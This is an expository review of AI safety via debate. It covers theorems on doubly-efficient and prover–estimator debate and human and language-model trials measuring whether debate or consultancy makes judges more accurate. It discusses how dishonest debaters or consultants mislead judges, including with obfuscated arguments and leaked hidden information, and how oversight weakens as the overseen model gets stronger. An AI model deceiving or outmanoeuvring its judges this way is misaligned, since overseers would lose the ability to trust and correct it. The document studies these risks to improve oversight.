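The theorem applies only if Alice can write out the whole argument and people could check it given enough time. In another version of the caffeine example, the researcher asks only the question, and Alice writes the plan with a justification for each part. M then consists of checking whether each part of the justification is clearly correct, then carrying out the plan. Both stages can require a great many human judgements, but the verifier tests at most one step.

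Doubly-efficient debate therefore covers the class MA with access to human judgement, the limit Barnes and Christiano had expected for polynomial-time debaters. The judge does not have to read the whole proof, but the protocol does not restore the wider reach of the 2018 proposal.

Expert knowledge that comes from experience often does not take this form, and a capable AI system might reach a conclusion by a feasible computation that has no record humans can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a protocol could cover such cases while giving the honest debater an efficient strategy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later took up this question with prover–estimator debate. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the doubly-efficient paper "just a baby step" and expected later results to use extra oracles for rules of thumb that machines have and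 people lack.

The honest debaters also have to predict people extremely well. With K = 1, an honest Alice can lose a dispute if her figure is off by more than about a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conceded that this may assume too much ability in AI systems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) found that a debater could also use the remaining tolerance for error to leak hidden information and still win.

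### Why the theorems must hold for any oracle

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a weak verifier, limited to polynomial time, can settle any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful but untrusted prover. This seems to make the second debater unnecessary.

Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes x·y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These expressions can also be evaluated at other numbers, and the verifier catches a lying prover by testing its claims at randomly chosen ones. The verifier must therefore be able to compute each step for an input such as x = 17. A step such as "would a person find this clause in the contract ambiguous?" has no formula to rewrite as arithmetic. A person can say whether the clause is ambiguous when a condition is true or false, but not when the condition has the value 17.

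A theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem is false for some oracles. The 2018 debate theorem does relativise, because it uses only the judge's verdict at the end of each possible exchange, regardless of whether the judge consulted an oracle. This difference is the main theoretical reason for using two competing debaters.

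The alignment team at UK AISI holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, accept this requirement but ask whether a protocol with a single prover can meet it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that in general it can't. If a computation's output depends on every oracle answer, as parity does, a prover can change the output by lying about any one answer, so the verifier would have to check them all.

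Chen and colleagues found that one prover is enough when the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. For example, if a dishonest prover would have to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, a verifier that checks 300 answers at random will miss every false one less than 5% of the time. The full protocols also require the prover to show that it asked the right questions and to commit itself before it knows which answers the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles with a simple algebraic form, which could describe a database but is unlikely to describe a person.

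Robustness allows a few answers to be completely wrong, whereas the Lipschitz condition allows all of them to be slightly off. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption about human judgement, and suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. This would remove scattered mistakes but not shared ones, so an argument that relies on many questions that most people get wrong can still exceed the permitted fraction of wrong answers.

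### How little of a debate the verifier has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a verifier has to read, which the earlier theorems had left vague. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the verifier must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and nothing is random.

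Alice writes down the output of every gate in a computation with s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Bob gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads this number, which takes log₂ s bits, and then the gate's output and two inputs, for a total of log₂ s + 3 bits, or about 33 for a billion gates.

No protocol can do much better. Each bit the verifier reads can determine which of two positions it reads next, so a verifier that reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the verifier must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Letting the verifier make random choices saves at most about three bits.

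The main theorem is that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly when the verifier reads only a number of bits proportional to log n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each size of question. The proof applies the method to the verifier's own work. In a 2018-style debate, that work is a computation of polynomial size, so Alice can write it out too and Bob can point to an error in it. Every problem that such a debate can settle can therefore also be settled by one in which the verifier reads very little.

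The 2026 paper gives the example of a question a million bits long and says about 20 queries are enough, however hard the problem is. That is too optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit, log₂ of a million. The upper limit depends on the size of the computation and is 43 bits for a trillion gates, which is still tiny.

However, they count bits rather than human judgements. Of the 33 bits in the billion-gate example, 30 only specify where the verifier should look, and checking a logic gate takes no human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the count changes when debaters have limited computing power or when the protocol includes questions about human values. In the noisy protocol of 2023, finding the disputed step already took little work, and all 20 million questions go into measuring how people would judge that step.

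## Experiments on whether debate makes judges more accurate

The theorems take the judge's answers as given, so they don't show whether a person who hears a debate ends up believing something true. Experimenters can test this with questions whose answers they know. A judge who doesn't know the answers hears a debate and picks a side, and the experimenter compares how often the judge is right with how often the judge is right using some other method. Most of the early trials took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. Most people who skim the story get the harder questions wrong, while careful readers agree on the answers.

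### Two trials without a gain

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to argue about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each question came with two answers, the right one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. For each answer, the writers produced an argument of at most 500 characters, with up to three quotations from the story. They earned a larger bonus for persuading a judge of a wrong answer than of a right one. The 194 judges, all Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds per question and could search the story during that time.

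Workers who had only the story chose correctly 62.5–70.2% of the time, depending on how the team had selected the wrong answer. Workers who also had the quotations chose correctly 72.3–74.0% of the time, and adding arguments to the quotations brought no further improvement (67.7–71.7%). Of the 91 workers who answered a survey, almost a quarter said they distrusted and ignored the arguments.

The two arguments in each pair were independent, so neither pointed out flaws in the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired ten professional writers to add counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured a group of humans. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both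 sides quoted the same line, in which the ship says that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. In the counter-argument, the writer defending the bounty hunter answer then accused the honest side of deception.

This time 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 74.8% right and 17.5% wrong when they had only the story and the quotations. When the pay scheme rewarded caution more heavily, the error rates were almost the same, at 13.3% with arguments and 13.7% without. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a trial this small could easily miss a modest effect.

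Both trials were demanding tests of debate because the judges in the comparison group already had much of the evidence that a debate would bring out. They could look through the story, and they had quotations that writers for both sides had picked.

### Hiding the story from the judge

A group at New York University then ran debates in which only the debaters could read the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, call this set-up an information-asymmetric debate. It lets ordinary people act as experts without being cleverer than the judge.

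Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team and six were from the research team. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. The judge could question both sides, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. On average, judges saw 3.5% of the story.

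The comparison condition was consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer. A coin toss decides whether the expert defends the right answer or the wrong one, and the judge knows this. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback, in which the AI system is as likely to mislead the rater as to help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy also resembles ordinary use, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

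In the trial by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 25. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. No separate group of judges answered alone, but before 91% of the debates, judges put the probability of either answer between 45% and 55%. Debate therefore raised their accuracy from near chance to 84%. Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could reach at most 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

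The scoring rule gives a second comparison with a judge who hears nobody. Judges earned

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they asked for. Someone who says 50% at the outset and stops there scores −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges of consultancies would have done better by not listening, even though they were right about three times in four, because a confident mistake is so expensive. Giving the right answer only 5% scores −4.3. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the shortfall.

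The group acknowledged weaknesses in its evidence. It began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy condition until June, the mix of debaters changed over those months, and the same people judged many debates. Judges' accuracy also varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 debates they judged between them.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were no more accurate with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). In consultancy, judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%), probably because they noticed that its arguments for wrong answers were strained.

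The group also reviewed the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each human condition, and noted their causes. A verdict could have several causes. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence from the story. In 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition that the judge held. In consultancies, the most common cause, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

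### Language models as debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the story from the judges, but used language models as the debaters. To get stronger arguments without training a model, the team had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. The team chose 21 human judges from a pool of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. These judges made 953 judgements.

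In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% for human judges with a consultant and 88% for those with a debate. Language model judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

The paper's tournament ranked 20 versions of the debaters by how often a judge sided with them. The judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. The debate result is encouraging for training, where a developer can reward persuasion but cannot check the truth. However, training would search much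 harder for ways to fool a judge than picking the best of 16 drafts did.

Taking a majority vote over three judgements of the same debate raised a GPT-4-Turbo judge's accuracy by about four percentage points, but adding more votes brought no further gain. Some of the judge's mistakes were therefore random, and the rest were too consistent for voting to correct. In consultancy, voting made the verdicts slightly worse.

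### Questions with nothing to hide

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments from reading questions to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Weaker language models judged stronger ones. In the new tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw but was less skilled at them.

Judges were again more accurate with debate than with a consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time. But on the tasks without a hidden text, debate gave judges little or no advantage over answering directly. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a significant advantage over direct answering would have been strong evidence for debate, but that they had not seen one. They remained optimistic, partly because judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable.

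The table puts the trials side by side. The ranges for the single-turn trial cover three groups of questions.

| Trial | Task | Debaters | Judges and sample | With debate | Without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Stories, 90 seconds to search | People, one argument per side | 194 people, three per question | 67.7–71.7% | Story and quotations 72.3–74.0%; story only 62.5–70.2% |
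| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Stories, five minutes to search | People, argument and reply | 16 people | 72.2% | Story and quotations 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | People | 19 people; 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 84% | Consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4 | Same group; 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 78% | Consultancy 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 people; 953 judgements in all | 88% | Consultancy 78%; judge alone 60% |
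| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | GPT-4-Turbo | Language models; 47 questions | 76% | Consultancy 54%; judge alone 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues | Mathematics, code, logic, images | Stronger language models | Weaker language models | Better than consultancy | Judge alone about as good, or slightly worse |

### Why beating a consultant is weak evidence

A consultant who lies half the time can make a judge less accurate. If a judge who would get 70% of questions right without help believes whatever the consultant says, she drops to 50%. A debate that left her at 70% would then beat consultancy by 20 points without having helped her. To show that debate improves judgement, an experiment needs to compare judges' accuracy after debate with that of judges working alone, or with the same judges' accuracy beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through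 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made the second comparison and found that accuracy improved for people but not consistently for weaker models.

Consultancy also differs from debate in that the judge hears a case for only one answer. Hearing a case for both could help the judge even if the two speakers never replied to each other. Experimenters can test this with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two separate consultants, one for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports the following judge accuracies for debaters and consultants trained for the study.

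| Questions | Debate | Double consultancy | Single consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 82.2% | 73.5% |
| Hard | 65.7% | 62.0% | 56.7% |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, on both easy and hard questions. Compared with double consultancy, debate's advantage was 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones. Most of the advantage over single consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides, and only the remainder can come from the debaters answering each other.

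Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss is artificial, since a real model usually defends the answer it thinks is right. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues compared this with open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must argue against it. Judges were less likely to reward wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy. This is better evidence for using debate to produce training rewards than the comparison with coin-toss consultancy, because neither the consultant nor the debater who chooses is forced to lie.

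### A hidden text and a gap in reasoning

Debate has most clearly made judges more accurate in trials where the debaters can read a story and the judge cannot. The judge lacks one specific thing, the text, and the debaters can supply parts of it through quotations that are certified as genuine. A debater can choose which passages to quote but cannot invent one, just as a debater in the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits could choose which pixels to reveal but could not fake one.

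Khan and colleagues found that a GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate when the debaters could argue but not quote, more accurate with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. In the first trial by Parrish and colleagues, quotations had also helped and arguments had not. Khan and colleagues warn that without certified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

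When the judge lacks the ability to reason through a question, the debaters have nothing comparable to quote. A judge who cannot follow a proof may already have every line of it. The honest debater can point to the faulty line, but the judge must still work out who is right about it, which takes the ability she lacks. Debate could still help by directing her attention to a step small enough for her to check, which was the original idea. The hidden-story trials give little evidence on whether it does, because showing the judge a decisive sentence is enough to explain their results.

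Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested debate with judges weaker than the debaters. They used 620 cases, drawn from three sets of expert-level questions, in which two strong models had reached different answers and exactly one was right. Each model defended its own answer to a weak judge, either GPT-4o-mini or the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The judges got 19.6% right alone, 57.0% after reading the two models separately, and 49.2% after a debate.

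Accuracy rose from 19.6% to 49.2%, but the debate had already reduced the choice to two answers, so tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Always siding with the stronger model of each pair would have scored 64.6%. On the hardest question set, Humanity's Last Exam, judges of debates were right between 33% and 44% of the time, so they sided with the mistaken model more often than not. However, the judges were very weak, and the team selected only questions on which strong models disagree. The wrong answers were also honest mistakes, whereas the theory is concerned with debaters who knowingly defend wrong answers. Even so, the trial shows that a debate can leave a judge less accurate than two separate explanations when the reasoning is what makes a question difficult.

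### When a critic helps a weaker judge

The trials of 2022 to 2024 used models that developers have since replaced several times. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks in which nothing is hidden from the judge, using newer models and a fairer comparison. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, read the solution and decided for itself whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

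They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right solutions and a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also examined the judges' written reasoning to see how often a judge worked through the problem instead of summarising what the speakers had said. The last column covers correct verdicts.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 | Judge did its own checking, without critic → with critic |
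|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, although a simpler prompt for the judge reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. The gains came largely from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards a model for bad work.

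Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. Being stronger overall is not enough, since the debaters were better than the judges at solving the problems in all five pairings, but debate produced no gain in two of them. In those two, the critics were no better than the judges at assessing a finished solution, and the judges did their own checking less often once they had a critic. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the trial cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The team describes its finding as a hypothesis that fits five cases.

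Where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. The judge was in effect relying on the critic's ability. That works well with an honest critic, and nobody had trained this one to win or assigned it a false position. The results don't show how the judge would do against a critic with a reason to deceive.

The gap in skill between judge and debaters may also become too wide. Engels, Baek and colleagues studied this in *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), using four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. They rated the players with Elo, the chess system that measures skill from wins and losses. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at any given rating gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

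This seems to conflict with the finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. But the tournament by Khan and colleagues covered a modest range of models, and the stronger ones were better at finding genuine quotations that any reader could understand. That judges became more accurate over this range does not mean the same judge could oversee much stronger debaters.

### What the trials can show about the theorems

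None of these trials tested the protocols in the theorems. Khan and colleagues note that the 2018 scheme is stricter than theirs, because its judge decides the whole debate by ruling on one small part. In all of these trials, the judges read the whole debate and formed an overall impression. No debater had to split a claim into subclaims and defend whichever one the opponent chose. The trials therefore did not test whether people can settle a very large argument by judging one step of it.

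Later rounds generally mattered less in these experiments than they do in the theory. In the prime-counting game, the judge learns nothing from the opening statements, since one side says 25 and the other says 26, and gets all the useful information in the last round. In the experiments with language models, judges got nearly all of it in the first round. Arnesen and colleagues found judges as accurate after one turn as after two. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse after that. Elasky and colleagues could remove every rebuttal without a measurable loss of accuracy. People may need the later rounds more, since Michael and colleagues blamed a judge for stopping after the first round in a quarter of the human debates that ended in a mistake. But the results mostly show the value of a good opening case against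 an answer, which is much less than debate should achieve according to the theorems.

The theorems also concern the best possible play, while most of the debaters had no training for the game. An honest debater's win rate of 84% or 88% could fall against a more skilful liar or rise with a more skilful honest debater. Michael and colleagues mention that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon. A few hundred debates against particular opponents cannot establish completeness, which has to hold against every opponent.

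The trials score the judge against an answer key that does not depend on the judge's opinion, a measure that the later theorems leave out. When a dishonest debater won by appealing to a false intuition, Michael and colleagues counted an error because the story contradicted it. Under doubly-efficient debate, the same answer would count as correct if most people shared the intuition, so the trials can detect systematic errors that the theorem cannot. But the accuracy figure alone does not show whether a wrong answer is the fault of the judge, the debaters or the rules.

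The dates limit how much these results could have influenced the theory. Doubly-efficient debate appeared in November 2023, the same month as the study by Michael and colleagues and before those by Khan and Kenton. Brown-Cohen, its lead author, also co-authored Kenton's study, so the two lines of work were in contact, but this does not show that the experiments changed the mathematics. Prover–estimator debate came after the trials of 2022 to 2024, but it addresses the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020.

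## Prover–estimator debate and the obfuscated-argument problem

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to name the false step. Prover–estimator debate drops this requirement. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to find a subclaim to which Bob assigned the wrong probability. If neither of them can locate the flaw in her argument, she can't identify such a subclaim, so she gains nothing from the argument.

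Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025. The main theorem in the first preprint contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. The protocol returns to splitting claims into smaller ones, a step that doubly-efficient debate had dropped. Alice and Bob write out only the branch of the argument they discuss, so the full argument can be much longer than what they write.

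### How a debate runs

Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A yes or no is then drawn at random, with Bob's probability as the chance of a yes, and Alice earns a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer. If she said yes and Bob gave 90%, she has a 90% chance of the reward. The debate then goes through d rounds with the same steps.

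1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule, M_D, determines whether the claim is true from the truth of the subclaims. It might require all of them to hold, or most of them.
3. Bob estimates the subclaims. They may depend on one another, so he gives a probability for every combination of true and false.
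4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and M_D turns these marks into a result for the current claim.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount is proportional to the difference. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
6. Alice picks one subclaim as the next claim to debate, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

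Suppose Bob gave a claim a 90% probability, but his estimates for its subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she gains an average of 0.3 times that round's stake. Bob can avoid this loss by making his estimates consistent from one round to the next.

Human judgement enters only at the end, when the human-judgement oracle, O, answers one question about the last claim. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for this question, so she cannot tailor it to what has happened. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named. The stakes rise by a constant factor each round, so this last reward is the largest. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's simplified description, the judge also checks whether Bob's estimates agree between rounds, but in the formal protocol this check is a calculation.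 The oracle here always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas the 2023 oracle could answer randomly.

### One false subclaim among twenty

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into 20 subclaims that must all hold. One is false, and neither debater has any idea which. For example, she might claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of 20 ranges. Under the earlier rules, Bob had to pick one subclaim to attack, so he would guess and pick a true one 19 times out of 20.

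Now Bob can give the claim itself a probability of 0% and each subclaim 95%, assuming that exactly one subclaim is false. These figures are consistent, because the main claim fails whichever subclaim the draw marks as false. Alice therefore gains nothing from the consistency check and has to pick a subclaim. Suppose the judge rules on it directly. If she said that 95% was too low, she gains 0.05 in 19 cases out of 20 and loses 0.95 in the other, which averages zero. If she said it was too high, she loses 0.05 in 19 cases and gains 0.95 in the other, which also averages zero.

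Splitting further does not help her. If she divides the subclaim she picked into 20 smaller ones, Bob gives each a 99.75% chance of being true, because each now has a 1 in 400 chance of being the false one. She also misses the starting reward, since Bob gave her original claim no chance of being true.

Alice could gain by knowing more than Bob. If she knew that the flaw was in the first ten subclaims, she could pick one of the last ten, say that 95% was too low, and gain 0.05 every time. Bob should then have given each of the first ten 90% and each of the others 100%. Under the 2025 announcement, a reader, Gurkenglas, asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that in the theory both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as when they are the same model or similar ones. He thought Alice should be unable to hide things from Bob if he can also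 read her thoughts or her context. He added that this fails if Alice is stronger than Bob or a very different model, because she can then make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

### How Bob finds estimates that Alice cannot beat

In most arguments Alice will know a little about many subclaims, and Bob has to make sure that she cannot use any of this knowledge to gain an advantage. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can, using an idea called outcome indistinguishability. Bob's estimates have to pass every test that Alice could apply, but they do not have to match the truth. A test here is a small calculation, using Alice's strategy, that is meant to distinguish the true answers from answers drawn at random with Bob's probabilities.

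The proof builds these estimates step by step, starting with all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims equally likely. Each time some test can tell Bob's answers from the true ones, the proof shifts his estimates in the direction that reduces the difference. This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many shifts it takes until no test works. Each shift adds a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy, so the finished Bob needs only a bounded multiple of Alice's compute.

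Nobody could carry out this construction for a hard question, because every shift requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob of limited size exists but gives no feasible way to find him, so training would have to find him. Jacob Pfau, who helped draft the debate-based safety case, raised this in the discussion as a possible reason to doubt the result's practical relevance.

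The soundness guarantee follows. For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob for whom

Alice's average reward ≤ P(her first answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here 1/ρ^(d+1) is the starting reward, and η is a small margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation. If Alice's first answer is wrong on 30% of questions, she earns at most 70% of the starting reward, plus η. This guarantee holds even if she splits her claims in ways that nobody can evaluate, but it applies to her average over many questions, so she may still gain from a false answer to a particular one.

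### Stability

Bob could give the same estimates to an honest Alice. Suppose her claim follows from 20 subclaims, all of them true. Bob gives the claim 0% and each subclaim 95%, as if exactly one subclaim were false and he didn't know which. His estimates are consistent, and he is off by only 5 percentage points on any single subclaim. The error Alice can expose is therefore small, even though Bob has given a true claim 0%.

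The protocol therefore needs a limit on how far small errors about subclaims can add up, and this limit is the stability parameter ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if

error about the main claim ≤ ρ × largest error about any single subclaim

where Bob may choose which subclaims go wrong together. This plays the same part as the K-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, but it applies to each split of a claim instead of to the whole computation.

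Suppose the claim that a drug works counts as true if more than half of 20 studies support it, and 15 do. If Bob's estimate for each study is off by at most one percentage point, a draw from his estimates gets at most 0.2 studies wrong on average. The verdict changes only if at least five are wrong in the same draw, which can happen at most 4% of the time given that average. A one-point error on each study can therefore shift the estimate for the main claim by at most four points, so ρ = 4 is enough. The same is true for 200 studies if 150 of them support the drug.

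When a conclusion depends on every claim in a chain of q claims, one false claim overturns it. Bob can arrange his errors so that a different claim fails each time. If each claim has a 1% chance of failing and no two fail together, a chain of 20 claims fails 20% of the time. For such a chain, ρ = q. Long proofs have this form, as does the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors.

### Why the stakes rise

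An honest Alice relies on the rising stakes to penalize Bob for a false estimate. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, and Bob can dilute his error by at most the same factor at each split.

Suppose that ρ = 4, there are two rounds, and Alice's claim is true but Bob gives it 0%. This saves him the starting reward of 1/64. If he gives honest estimates for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is true, and Alice exposes an error of 1. He can instead spread the error over the subclaims, but by the definition of stability he must be off by at least 1/4 on one of them, and Alice picks that one. In the next round he can reduce the error to 1/16 at best before the judge rules.

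| Where Bob stops lying | Error that Alice exposes | Stake | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for the first split | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Estimates for the second split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Never, so the judge corrects him | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Bob loses 1/16 wherever he stops, but lying saved him only 1/64. Mixing these approaches does no better, so his best reply to an honest Alice is to be honest too.

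The completeness guarantee states this in general. It requires that Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and can split her claims in a ρ-stable way. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, then on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. She needs only one stable way to split each claim, even if unstable ones also exist.

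If the argument made by Alice, the prover, is less stable than the stakes allow for, she can lose most of this reward. With three rounds and stakes set for ρ = 4, she should earn 1/256. But if each claim is split into a chain of 20 claims, Bob, the estimator, can deny her true answer and leave an error of only 1/8,000 when the judge rules, so she can earn at most 1/8,000.

### The equilibrium result

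The soundness proof constructs a strategy for Bob based on Alice's, so in the combined theorem Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds. The outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium if Bob responds as well as possible and Alice commits to the strategy that does best against such responses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training in the same order, with several updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that Alice always trains against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy.

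In every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. The result requires that she can answer the subclaims on all but a fraction ε of questions, that she can split her claims stably on all but a fraction ε, and that neither debater could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy. An honest Alice would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), while an Alice who is wrong on a fraction γ of questions earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) plus small margins. If γ reached 5ε, she would gain too much by becoming honest for her current strategy to be part of an approximate equilibrium.

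With ε = 1%, this makes more than 95% of answers correct. But with ρ = 4 and three rounds, training would have to bring each debater within 1/25,600 of its best payoff, in a game where the judge's ruling alone can be worth up to 1. No theorem shows that training a language model gets that close.

If no suitable arguments exist and Bob is well trained, an Alice who gives wrong answers will earn noticeably less than the starting reward. A developer can see this from her average payoff without knowing any of the right answers. The method would then fail visibly on those questions instead of rewarding false answers undetected.

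### The price in debates and in computing power

If an argument is built by splitting each claim into 20 subclaims, three rounds in a row, it has 20³ = 8,000 claims at the bottom. If one of these is false and Bob can only guess where it is, under the earlier rules he finds it on average once in 8,000 debates. Training would therefore include hardly any debates in which Alice was penalized for lying.

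Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that prover–estimator debate reduces the number of debates per useful signal from about q^d to about ρ^d. For the drug studies, with ρ = 4, that is 64 debates instead of 8,000. For chains of 20 claims, ρ is 20, so the number is still 8,000. The rewards in the theorem are smaller by another factor of ρ, which raises the 64 debates to 256. Rewards also vary between debates, so telling such a small average difference from chance could take many more.

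The computation Bob needs limits how large q can be. His estimates have to cover all 2^q combinations of true and false subclaims, and the bound on his size grows with 2^(3q), which is 32,768 for q = 5, about a billion for q = 10 and about 10¹⁸ for q = 20. The bound also contains 1/η², which is about 655 million for the equilibrium result with ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three rounds. These are upper bounds, and a real Bob might need much less computation. But the claim that he needs computation comparable to Alice's holds only if q is a small constant.

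With a small q, Alice needs more rounds to cover an argument of the same length, and ρ matters more. If she splits each claim into five, she needs six rounds to reach at least 8,000 claims at the bottom. A useful signal then takes about 4⁶ = 4,096 debates at ρ = 4, and 64 at ρ = 2. The twenty-way example with 64 debates is misleading about what is practical because it combines a small ρ with a q too large for Bob to handle.

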